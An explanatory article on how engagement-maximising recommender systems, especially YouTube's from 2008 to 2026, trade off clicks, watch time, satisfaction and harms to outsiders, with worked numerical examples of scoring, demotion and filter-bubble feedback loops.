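# How recommender systems that maximise engagement neglect social and environmental consequences

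## What a recommender system maximises and what it leaves out

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommender systems produce YouTube's home page, the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), Spotify's playlists and the suggestions in online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query, because it estimates what a person might want from what that person and similar people did before.

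Every recommender system is designed to maximise some quantity, called its objective. On most large platforms, the objective is based mainly on engagement, meaning measured user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Critics blame the pursuit of engagement for political hostility, the spread of falsehoods and environmental damage, though researchers dispute much of this.

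### How the ranking works

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a simplified design that many commercial systems share; several of them worked on such systems at Meta, Google or Spotify. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then gathers candidates, cutting a stock of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. A slower model predicts how this user would react to each candidate, for example how likely a click, a like or a reply is. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total:

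score = Σ weight × predicted reaction

The sign Σ means "add up over all the kinds of reaction". As a last step, many systems compare the highest-ranked items with one another so that the user does not get ten videos on the same subject in a row.

X's "For You" feed follows this pattern, according to the documentation the company published with its code in May 2026. The feed draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the network. A model predicts the probability of each type of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. In August 2026 X also released the weighting parameters, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted.

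People choose the weights, and their choice strongly affects the ranking. A heavier weight on replies moves posts that provoke replies higher, even if nobody's tastes have changed. Weights can also count against an item. When Twitter published an earlier version of its formula in 2023, the Knight Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that a predicted "not interested" click counted heavily against a post.

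A score like this can go wrong in three ways, and fixing one does little to fix the others. Engagement may be a poor measure of what the user values. Even a perfect measure of the user's enjoyment would leave out the recommendation's effects on anyone else. Recommendations may also change the preferences they are meant to serve.

### Engagement as a proxy

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what people actually want. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) recounts that early recommenders often favoured the items users were most likely to click. This encouraged clickbait by rewarding catchy titles over good content. Designers turned to other measures, such as the time a reader spends on a page, but a system built to lengthen visits may reduce clickbait and increase compulsive use. The tendency of a measure to become less informative once people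 start using it as a target is usually called Goodhart's law.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that the gap between what a recommender system maximises and what its users want could persist even on a platform whose only goal was its users' happiness. The profit motive therefore need not be its only cause. They compare the platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. When a guest empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

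Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's judgement as what the user really wants. After each item, impulse carries the user on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It has had enough with probability 1 − q after each item, and gains nothing from items after that point. Let v be the average value of an item while the user still wants more, and W the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average a visit then contains 1/(1 − q) items that the user wanted and p/(1 − p) more that impulse alone added, so its net worth is

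(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With illustrative values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items. At p = 0.5 the average visit lasts six items and is worth 1.5. At p = 0.7 it lasts 7.3 items and is worth less than 0.2. Just above p = 0.71 its worth turns negative, and the user quits altogether. A platform that tracked only the length of visits would have seen steady improvement until the user quit. Raising q also lengthens visits but makes them more worthwhile, so a platform can't tell from length alone whether p or q has risen.

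How far engagement departs from what people value is still unclear, but the evidence so far suggests a gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, 2026), young adults who designed an ideal news feed for an imaginary person prioritised values such as accuracy and diversity. They considered the results more satisfying and of higher quality, though people probably find it easier to prioritise such values when choosing for someone else. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values they had stated in a survey. The ranking was more likely to increase the exposure of posts that clashed with a user's values than of posts that matched them. Platforms still rely on engagement because it is easy to measure, as Epstein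 explained in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

One response by platforms is to survey a small share of users about what they saw, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add those predictions to the score. YouTube, which relied on clicks early on, has moved in this direction. Predicted survey answers are still proxies, though they can be better proxies than clicks.

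### Effects outside the exchange

A platform that had completely solved the proxy problem would rank videos by exactly how much each viewer would value them on reflection. Its score would still include only the viewer's satisfaction.

In economics, an externality is an effect on people or things outside an exchange. Here the exchange is between user and platform, and the recommender's objective leaves out effects on anything else. In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues give the examples of product recommendations that harm the environment and driving directions that send traffic through calm neighbourhoods. A recommender can also send crowds to a formerly obscure place. Even a flawless survey of user satisfaction would miss these effects, because the shopper, the driver and the tourist may all be delighted.

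Such a score produces the same ranking whether the harm to outsiders is large or nil, so it does not favour harm. The omission is harmless when the most satisfying video is too, but it does damage when satisfaction and outside harm go together, because the system will then rank a video higher for the smallest gain to the viewer, however much it harms others. Viewers' consciences are a partial safeguard at best. Some people will mark down a video they believe to be harmful, but people who believe a misleading video have no reason to.

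An invented example shows the size of the correction needed. Video A has a predicted satisfaction of 4.6 on a five-point scale and does 1.0 unit of harm to people who never watch it. Video B has a satisfaction of 4.4 and does 0.1 units of harm. Let the score be

score = satisfaction − λ × harm

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the weight on harm, or how much satisfaction the platform will give up to prevent one unit of it.

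| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 4.40 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 4.39 | A |
| 0.5 | 4.10 | 4.35 | B |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.30 | B |

The two videos tie when 4.6 − λ = 4.4 − 0.1λ, which gives λ = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Above that value, B scores higher. The viewer then loses 0.2 points of satisfaction, and other people avoid 0.9 units of harm.

Unless somebody sets λ, it is zero, because a score contains only the terms that people put into it. Machine learning does not add the missing term by itself, because the models learn to predict users' reactions from records of those reactions. The navigation app that sent cars down the newly congested street has no record of how the people living there reacted.

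Optimising an objective can reduce things that people value but the objective omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people care about, an objective that includes only some of them, and limited resources that force trade-offs. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and raise the score, so optimisation would not yet have converged.

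Their worked example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, an objective that counts only revenue and engagement quality pushes those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The theorem assumes that attributes compete for the same resources and that optimisation runs to completion. A real feed may not meet either condition, and a platform can sometimes show a less harmful video without losing revenue or engagement. The result is therefore a reason to expect problems, but it doesn't estimate how large they will be.

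In practice λ is above zero for some harms. Platforms remove prohibited content and demote clickbait, abuse and misinformation. In the 2021 case studies, designers typically noticed a problem, built a classifier from examples labelled by people, and adjusted the ranking. The problems most visible to designers therefore get attention first, and environmental effects have not been among them. Stray and colleagues listed environmental sustainability as a value for recommenders, but it had not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in the literature they reviewed or in their survey of about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition.

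Even a platform willing to set λ has to measure harm, which is hard to do for a single video. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that adding an objective such as lower polarisation or less harm requires data beyond the engagement data a platform already has. One video's contribution to hostility or carbon emissions is tiny, delayed and mixed up with everything else its viewers see and do. Many viewers would have found the same material anyway, so the recommendation causes less harm than the video does. Harm can also depend on who is watching and what else they are shown. A diet video may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder who is shown one after another. People also disagree about what counts as harm, as arguments over the definition of hate speech show.

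### Preferences that move

The calculations so far assume that the user's tastes are fixed. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. If such shifts are possible, a recommender can raise future satisfaction either by finding what a person likes or by changing the person to like what is easy to supply. Measuring satisfaction perfectly would not prevent the second, because the changed person really is satisfied. Accounting for outside harm would not prevent it either, unless somebody decides that the change itself is a harm, which requires judging whether the earlier or the later preferences should count.

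Stray and colleagues cite several simulations of different designs in which recommendations pushed users' preferences towards extremes, but they call the empirical evidence mixed. They also note that most recommenders in use are "myopic", meaning that they rank items by the user's immediate response. Such a system could shift preferences by accident but cannot plan to. Researchers have been studying whether a recommender could learn to plan such shifts since 2019.

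### Filter bubbles, echo chambers, rabbit holes and polarisation

Much of the argument about outside harm concerns politics, where writers rely on a few terms and often use them interchangeably.

A filter bubble is a narrowed selection of content produced by personalisation. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term and popularised it in his 2011 book. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* defines an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can magnify the messages inside it and insulate them from rebuttal. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so it includes echo chambers that people create through their own choices. A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that grows more extreme or more concentrated on one theme. Polarisation of opinion is how much people disagree about political issues. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing side,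 which researchers often measure by asking people to rate both sides from 0 to 100 and taking the difference.

The literature uses the terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" more loosely. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats them as one idea. Across the 129 studies it reviewed, the results depended partly on the method. Computational studies of social networks often supported the existence of echo chambers, while surveys and studies of people's wider media exposure tended to challenge it.

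Echo chambers, filter bubbles and rabbit holes can each occur without the others. Someone who reads only one party's newspapers is in an echo chamber that no algorithm made. The Reuters Institute's review estimates that 6 to 8 per cent of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers, but it also finds that search engines and social media generally lead to slightly more varied news use, the opposite of a filter bubble. A person whose video feed has narrowed to one viewpoint, but who watches the BBC news every evening, is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber. A series of ten increasingly specialised videos on tractor restoration is a rabbit hole without political content. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found that real users' mild ideological echo chambers came mainly from their own behaviour,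 while the recommender produced rabbit holes by favouring videos similar to the current one.

Narrower recommendations do not necessarily polarise people, at least in the short term. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave people more partisan video recommendations and detected no polarising effect on their attitudes (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Polarisation can also rise without recommender systems, as it began to do in the United States decades before social media existed.

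Polarisation of opinion and affective polarisation can also change independently. A voter who rates her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50 points. If her rating of the other party drops to 20, the gap grows to 60, even if her views on policy stay the same. Two parties can likewise move apart on taxation and remain on good terms. According to the Reuters Institute, polarisation of opinion has declined in many countries over the long run, while affective polarisation has risen in some.

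### The standard deviation as a unit of effect

Studies of these outcomes use scales that are hard to compare, such as 100-point ratings, five-point survey items and indexes of well-being, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely individuals differ. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If the gap between party ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points.

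Stray and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shakya and Christakis that followed people over time and linked social media use to a fall of 5 to 8 per cent of a standard deviation in self-reported mental health. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 48th or 47th percentile. An average fall of this size could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly worse or that a few people felt much worse.

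## YouTube's goals from 2008 to 2026, from clicks to viewer satisfaction

YouTube's engineers have changed what their recommender maximises several times since 2008. They started with popularity, then switched to clicks, then watch time, and then a mixture of measures that includes viewers' own ratings. Each change fixed a fault in the previous measure of what viewers wanted. None of these objectives included effects on anyone other than viewers, though YouTube dealt with some of those effects separately by overriding the ranking for certain kinds of video.

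The company's fullest account of these changes is *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021), a post by Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's search and discovery engineering. The post is a company's description of its own product, though papers by Google's engineers confirm parts of it.

### Popularity, clicks and watch time

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed the most popular ones on a single "Trending" page. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos got the same sports and music clips as everyone else. Few people watched videos from that page, and most viewing came from searches and from links that people shared on other sites.

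YouTube then turned to collaborative filtering, which suggests to each person what people with similar habits have watched. Goodrow described an early version in *Cristos Goodrow*, a January 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Engineers recorded which videos the same people watched close together in time and placed those videos near one another on a map. The map grouped videos by language and subject, although nobody had labelled either. A researcher from Turkey working in the United States had assumed that YouTube could not cope with bilingual viewers, but she found that an academic video in English led to more English videos and a baklava recipe in Turkish led to more Turkish ones.

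YouTube at first designed its suggestions to produce views, so a click counted in a video's favour even if the viewer left within seconds. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a 2011 Wimbledon match, who clicks on one video after another and finds only people in their bedrooms talking about it.

In 2012 YouTube announced a different goal in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to Goodrow, but YouTube reported in the post that total viewing time rose. A team that still judged itself by clicks would probably have reversed the change.

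YouTube now wanted suggestions that lengthened the whole visit, including the time spent on videos watched after the suggested one. It therefore warned creators that cutting a video short to improve the percentage watched would not help, and that padding one out could backfire. In the post, YouTube reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, and added that longer viewing gave creators more chances to earn money. But longer visits don't always mean happier viewers, because impulse also lengthens visits, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with their potato-chip model.

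YouTube also set a company-wide target of a billion hours of watch time a day. At the time, people were watching about 100 million hours a day, compared with 5 billion hours of television, according to a magazine feature that VideoNuze reposted. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later called the target "a religion at YouTube". Viewing had passed a billion hours a day by the time of Goodrow's 2020 interview.

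The same feature reports that misinformation, including flat-earth videos, spread on YouTube during those years. The timing alone doesn't show that the target was responsible, since YouTube was growing quickly. *Was this Google Executive deeply misinformed or lying in the New York Times?* (2019) sets out a mechanism proposed by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on the recommender. Conspiracy theorists watch far more YouTube than people who trust a range of media, so a system that maximises time on YouTube gains from videos claiming that all other media lie. A viewer who accepts the claim gives up newspapers and television and has more time for YouTube. This mechanism requires the system to credit a video with some of the viewing that follows it, as YouTube's 2012 goal did in principle.

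### How the 2016 system predicted watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) was the first detailed account of how YouTube used deep learning to pursue this goal. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second scored them.

Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes a passage saying that the ranking network's objective was generally "a simple function of expected watch time per impression". An impression is one showing of a video's title and thumbnail to one person. Expected watch time per impression depends on both how likely the person is to click and how long they then watch, so neither an enticing thumbnail nor a long video is enough by itself.

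The engineers estimated this quantity with a modified form of logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of an event, here the number of impressions that led to a click divided by the number that did not. Covington and colleagues weighted each clicked impression by its watch time and gave every other impression a weight of 1. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives this scheme in full.

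Suppose that 1,000 impressions of a video lead to 50 clicks, and each click to 4 minutes of viewing. The unweighted odds of a click are 50/950, or about 0.05. With the weights, the 50 clicks count as 200, and the model learns odds of

(50 × 4)/950 = 200/950 ≈ 0.21

The true average is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes per impression. The learned odds are close to this because they divide the same 200 minutes by the 950 impressions that people didn't click. They equal the true average multiplied by 1/(1 − click rate), so they are about 5 per cent too high in this example but would be 43 per cent too high if people clicked on 30 per cent of impressions. The shortcut works on YouTube because people don't click on most of the thumbnails they see.

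A second video might draw 100 clicks from 1,000 impressions, but with each viewer watching for only a minute. A click-based system would rank it first. The watch-time system ranks it well below the video that drew half as many clicks, because its weighted odds are 100/900, or about 0.11.

### Surveys and valued watch time

Time spent watching was still an imperfect guide to what viewers valued. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Goodrow recalled flicking through television channels late at night and ending up watching *Under Siege 2*. If asked the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. To address this gap between impulse and reflection, which Kleinberg and colleagues later modelled, YouTube asked viewers for their reflective judgement.

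YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. It counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because most people never answer, a model predicts the ratings they would give, and the recommender can favour videos that a viewer is likely to rate highly the next day.

YouTube tests the model by keeping some survey answers out of its training and comparing them with the predictions. This measures how well the model predicts the ratings of people who respond, but not whether people who ignore surveys feel the same way. Valued watch time also favours long viewing, since 40 minutes on a video rated four stars count eight times as much as 5 minutes on a video rated five.

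YouTube also uses likes, dislikes and shares as evidence of satisfaction, and adjusts for how each person uses them. If someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate one or two stars, their shares count for little. Subscriptions were harder to interpret than expected. Some frequent viewers told YouTube they hadn't subscribed to a channel because they couldn't afford to pay, although subscribing is free. Others had subscribed to channels they never watched, to congratulate the creator.

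The move to satisfaction is hard to date precisely. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". But in a paper from the same year, Covington and colleagues still described the final ranking as based on expected watch time. Fortune also reported that YouTube was developing a new internal metric, "quality watch time", whose influence would extend beyond recommendations. Most likely, YouTube gradually added measures of satisfaction to a system that continued to predict clicks and watch time.

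### Combining engagement with satisfaction

A paper from 2019 describes such a mixture. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, present a ranking system for the suggestions beside or below a video. For each of a few hundred candidates it predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and whether the viewer will dismiss the suggestion. It then combines the predictions by what the engineers call weighted multiplication. In its usual form this is

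score = (prediction 1)^w₁ × (prediction 2)^w₂ × …

where each w is a weight. With positive weights, one prediction close to zero pulls down the entire score, so a video that people will probably click on but almost certainly won't like does badly. The engineers set the weights by hand, looking for good results on both engagement and satisfaction. How much watch time YouTube should give up for a higher rating was therefore their decision, and the paper does not disclose the values they chose.

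The predictions can interfere with one another, because the features that make a click likely may be of little use in predicting a rating. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into "experts", small sub-networks available to every prediction. A separate gate for each prediction learns how much to rely on each expert. In a live test on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 per cent and survey satisfaction by 3.07 per cent. An ordinary network using the same amount of computation raised them by 0.1 and 1.89 per cent, so roughly 0.35 and 1.2 percentage points came from the new design and the rest from extra computation.

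The paper also deals with a feedback loop. People click more on whatever is at the top of a list, partly because of its position. A model trained on those clicks will score the top videos too highly and put them at the top again. The engineers added a small side network that estimates how much of a click is due to position and device, and ignored position when ranking new suggestions. This raised engagement by a further 0.24 per cent. The experiment corrected for only one kind of bias, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that many others exist, some of them unknown.

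### Credit for what viewers watch later

Engineers at Google had meanwhile applied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to the largest total reward over time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used it for one of YouTube's many candidate generators. Their model gives each video a probability of selection, given what the viewer has watched so far. When a viewer clicks on a suggested video, training raises the probability of that video in proportion to

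R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward from the suggestion and the later terms are rewards from whatever the viewer does next. Engineers chose the rewards to reflect different user activities, with zero for a video that nobody clicked on. They added them up over 4 to 10 hours. A video could therefore earn credit for an evening of viewing that it started, which the watch-time formula of 2016 did not allow. Whether such credit could also lead a recommender to change its users' tastes is a question researchers took up in 2019.

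Most of the paper is about learning from biased records, because the logs contain reactions only to videos that earlier systems chose to show. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points and an old system that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Simple training makes each item's probability proportional to its value times how often the old system showed it. The best item then gets a probability of 10/220, or 4.5 per cent, the same as the worst. Dividing by the old system's probabilities removes the distortion, and the model learns to choose the best item every time.

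On YouTube, this correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos. Watch time did not change significantly, but people viewed 0.53 per cent more videos, which the engineers took as a sign of greater enjoyment. Another correction accounted for YouTube showing a page of suggestions rather than one. It raised watch time by 0.85 per cent and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16 per cent, which the engineers also counted as an improvement. They said they were aiming for long-term satisfaction, but the results they discuss measure how much people watched.

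Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), another team with members from Google and YouTube, criticised most practical recommenders for estimating immediate engagement and ignoring longer-term effects on users' behaviour. They tested SlateQ, their reinforcement-learning design, on YouTube. By 2019, YouTube was trying to measure satisfaction and account for longer-term effects, but the published rewards and results were still mostly measures of engagement.

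### Language models and the system in use since 2025

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, October 2025), which Goodrow co-wrote, is the most recent detailed paper on YouTube's recommender. The PLUM system adapts Gemini, Google's family of large language models, to the first stage of recommendation, where it already supplies candidates for both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos.

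Older systems stored a separate list of learned numbers for each of millions of videos. PLUM instead gives each video a short code based on its content, adjusted so that videos people often watch together get similar codes. Engineers train the language model further on watch histories, video titles, descriptions and transcripts until it can handle these codes like words. They then train it to predict, from a viewer's history, the code of the next video the viewer clicked on.

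In this last step, the engineers give some clicks more weight than others by multiplying each example's contribution by a "handcrafted reward signal". In practice, they save computing by selecting more of the examples with high rewards. In a related experiment, they chose examples according to both engagement and satisfaction. The technology has changed a great deal since 2016, but people at YouTube still decide how to weight clicks.

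PLUM's long-video suggestions attracted 1.42 times as many clicks per impression as those of the best existing candidate generator. People watched each one for 0.72 times as long but got through a larger fraction of it, which suggests PLUM chose shorter videos. These suggestions would have scored worse if the goal had been to maximise minutes per view. When YouTube added PLUM's candidates to its live system, views of long videos rose by 0.80 per cent and satisfaction by 0.06 per cent, compared with giving the old generator the same number of extra places. For Shorts, both rose by 0.39 per cent.

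PLUM selects candidates and leaves the final order to other models, so the paper doesn't reveal the overall objective. YouTube's public statements describe that objective only in general terms, confirming that it includes satisfaction but giving no weights. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* that the company uses surveys, likes and dislikes to find out how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". He also said that language models help the system recognise what a video is like, whereas it previously had to memorise which viewers a video suited. More recently, PPC Land reported him as saying that YouTube creates a new ranking for each viewer at the start of a session, using their history, the time of day and the device.

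### When satisfied viewers are the problem

A better measure of satisfaction can still produce recommendations that YouTube does not want to make. Goodrow acknowledged that some viewers may tell YouTube they were very satisfied with flat-earth videos, but the company still did not want to recommend such "low-quality content". He thought clicks, watch time, surveys and likes worked well for music and entertainment, but that news and science also required judging the quality of the information.

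The table uses made-up figures to show why none of the earlier changes solved this problem. The first two videos are from the watch-time example. The third is a good tutorial, and the fourth is a flat-earth video that the system shows mainly to people open to the idea.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes per click | Minutes per impression | Share of time rated 4–5 stars | Valued minutes per impression |
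|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Late-night filler | 50 | 4 | 0.20 | 30% | 0.06 |
| Tutorial | 30 | 5 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Flat-earth video | 20 | 8 | 0.16 | 90% | 0.14 |

The video with the misleading thumbnail ranks first by clicks, and the filler video ranks first by watch time. Ranking by survey responses moves both to the bottom and the tutorial close to the top, but it puts the flat-earth video first because its viewers enjoyed it and rated it honestly. Their ratings don't reflect that the video misinformed them, and perhaps the people they go on to talk to.

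### Raters, classifiers and the 2019 demotion

YouTube's remedy was to override the score, as it had done for some kinds of video since 2011. That year it built classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, to find racy and violent videos and stop the recommender from suggesting them. In 2015 it began to demote sensational tabloid videos on the home page, and in 2016 it stopped recommending videos that might show children in risky situations.

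In 2017 YouTube began to favour sources it considered authoritative when people looked for news and information. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a company post from December 2019, names CNN, Fox News and the *Guardian* as examples. In January 2019 the company announced that it would also recommend fewer videos that contained harmful misinformation or were "borderline", meaning that they came close to breaking its rules. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expected the change to affect less than 1 per cent of the content on the site.

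Both overrides start with human raters. To judge authority, raters consider the speaker's and the channel's reputation, the expertise the subject requires and whether the video delivers what it promises. To identify borderline videos, they consider whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Each video they evaluate gets up to nine opinions, and specialists such as doctors assess videos on some subjects. Goodrow said in his 2020 interview that YouTube instructs raters to favour scientific consensus. YouTube then trains models to imitate the raters' decisions and applies the models to every video on the site.

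For news and information, YouTube ranks videos with higher authority scores higher. It demotes any video that a model classifies as borderline, even if viewers are likely to be satisfied with it. In the earlier formula, this means that YouTube set λ, the weight on harm, above zero for a category of harm that raters could recognise by watching a video. For entertainment, where Goodrow considered the usual signals sufficient, YouTube still relied mainly on viewers' responses.

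The demoted videos stayed available in search, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. Goodrow said YouTube did not delete them because misinformation changes quickly and often lacks the clear consensus that exists about terrorism or child safety. YouTube started with a small set of videos in the United States, then extended the policy to the United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa and other English-speaking countries, and began adding countries such as Brazil, France and Germany.

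By December 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes and reported that US watch time of borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to had fallen by 70 per cent on average. It compared the 28 days to 14 October 2019 with January, when it began the policy. The figure leaves out viewing from search, subscriptions and links on other sites. It also depends on YouTube's own classification, so a harmful video that the models failed to recognise would have been neither demoted nor counted.

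In 2021 Goodrow set a target of keeping the views that borderline videos get from recommendations below 0.5 per cent of all views on YouTube. If 0.5 per cent of views also made up 0.5 per cent of viewing time, that would be at least 5 million hours a day.

### YouTube's defence and what outsiders can check

Critics such as Chaslot argue that YouTube profits from conspiracy videos because they keep people watching. Goodrow replied for YouTube that such videos neither keep people watching nor make the company a profit. In YouTube's surveys, most viewers said they don't want borderline recommendations, and many said they find them upsetting. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with when it didn't limit them. Flat-earth videos outnumber round-earth videos but get far fewer views on average.

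YouTube's rules bar much borderline content from carrying advertisements, and many advertisers avoid the rest. Goodrow argued that each view of a borderline video is therefore a missed chance to show advertisements, and that such content also damages trust among advertisers, the public and policymakers.

This is a good answer to the charge that YouTube had a simple financial motive to spread misinformation, but it is less convincing about what a personalised recommender does. Such a system can show a video to just the small minority it satisfies, so an average across all viewers is a poor measure of its effect on them. The 0.5 per cent rise in watch time also came from demoting tabloid material, and demoting conspiracy theories may have a different effect. If changing the recommendations really cut viewing of borderline videos by 70 per cent, the recommender must have been supplying those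 videos to people willing to watch them.

The argument about advertising covers only the money each video earns directly. A conspiracy video with no advertisements could still earn YouTube money if it brought someone back to watch videos that carry them. Goodrow's post contains no revenue figures to show whether that happens often enough to outweigh the lost advertising and the damage to YouTube's reputation.

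Outsiders can check some parts of the defence by reading the guidelines for raters and advertisers, searching for flat-earth videos and looking up their view counts. They cannot check the 70 per cent fall, the 0.5 per cent rise in watch time, the survey results or the share of views that come from borderline recommendations, because these depend on the company's private records. *YouTube claims its crackdown on borderline content is actually working* (2019), a news report on the December announcement, pointed out that YouTube had not said exactly what it had changed or how many borderline videos it had recommended before and after.

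Brookings notes that outside researchers must rely on volunteers' donated watch histories or on recommendations that the researchers collect themselves. Audits since 2018 have used such methods to test the recommendations independently, but they cannot reproduce YouTube's totals. A YouTube policy page written in or after March 2021 still attributes the 70 per cent fall of 2019 to the policy.

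## How recommendation could narrow what people see, a hypothesis from 2011

In May 2011, while YouTube was still designing its suggestions to attract clicks, Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser, the president of the campaign group MoveOn, argued that Google, Facebook and other companies were giving each user a different selection of information without telling them. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview published the same day as the book, he called the result a "personal universe of information". He objected that what people click on, such as gossip, differs from what they need to know about, such as the war in Afghanistan.

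Pariser gave two examples in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*. Two people he knew had searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. Pariser, a liberal, had also deliberately befriended people with different politics on Facebook, but he noticed that he no longer saw their posts. He concluded that Facebook had tracked his clicks, found that he preferred progressive links, and stopped showing him the others. He suggested adding an "Important" button beside "Like" and ranking posts by a mixture of the two.

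Pariser expected personalisation to expose people to fewer new ideas and less information that challenged their views. Resilience's *Is the internet threatening democracy?* (2011) summarises his prediction that this would be bad for people and for democracy.

The BP searches show that personalisation can give two people different results, but they don't show that either person's results narrowed over time. The Facebook story does describe narrowing, and it suggests a mechanism that researchers have since studied in detail. The system chose what to show him, learned from his clicks on those items, and used what it had learned to choose again.

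### How a feed can narrow while tastes stay the same

Suppose a user clicks on 60 per cent of the items shown about topic A and 40 per cent of those about topic B. A recommender first shows 50 of each and gets 30 clicks on A and 20 on B. It then divides the next 100 recommendations in proportion to those clicks, showing 60 items about A and 40 about B. The user clicks on 36 of the A items and 16 of the B items, so A gets 36/52, or 69 per cent, of the following round.

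If x is A's share of one round, its share of the next is

0.6x / (0.6x + 0.4(1 − x))

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of A against B, x/(1 − x), by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds start at 1, so after n rounds they are 1.5ⁿ. After ten rounds they are about 58 to 1, and A fills 98 per cent of the feed. A user who preferred A by only 51 to 49 would reach the same feed after about 100 rounds.

The user's taste has not changed, but it now looks extreme in the records. In the next round, clicks on A outnumber clicks on B by about 86 to 1. Statisticians call such data confounded because they mix the user's preferences with the effects of the system's earlier choices.

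Correcting for the system's earlier choices, as Chen and colleagues did with YouTube's training data, would recover the true click rates of 60 and 40 per cent. But even with accurate estimates, a recommender that always showed the topic with the higher click rate would fill the feed with A at once.

One way to limit the narrowing is to reserve a fixed share of recommendations for exploration, meaning items that the system shows whatever it expects the user to do. If ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is that share, and the system divides it equally between the topics, A's next share becomes

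(1 − ε) × 0.6x / (0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)) + ε/2

| Topic A's share of the feed | No exploration | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| After 2 rounds | 69% | 67% | 64% |
| After 3 rounds | 77% | 72% | 68% |
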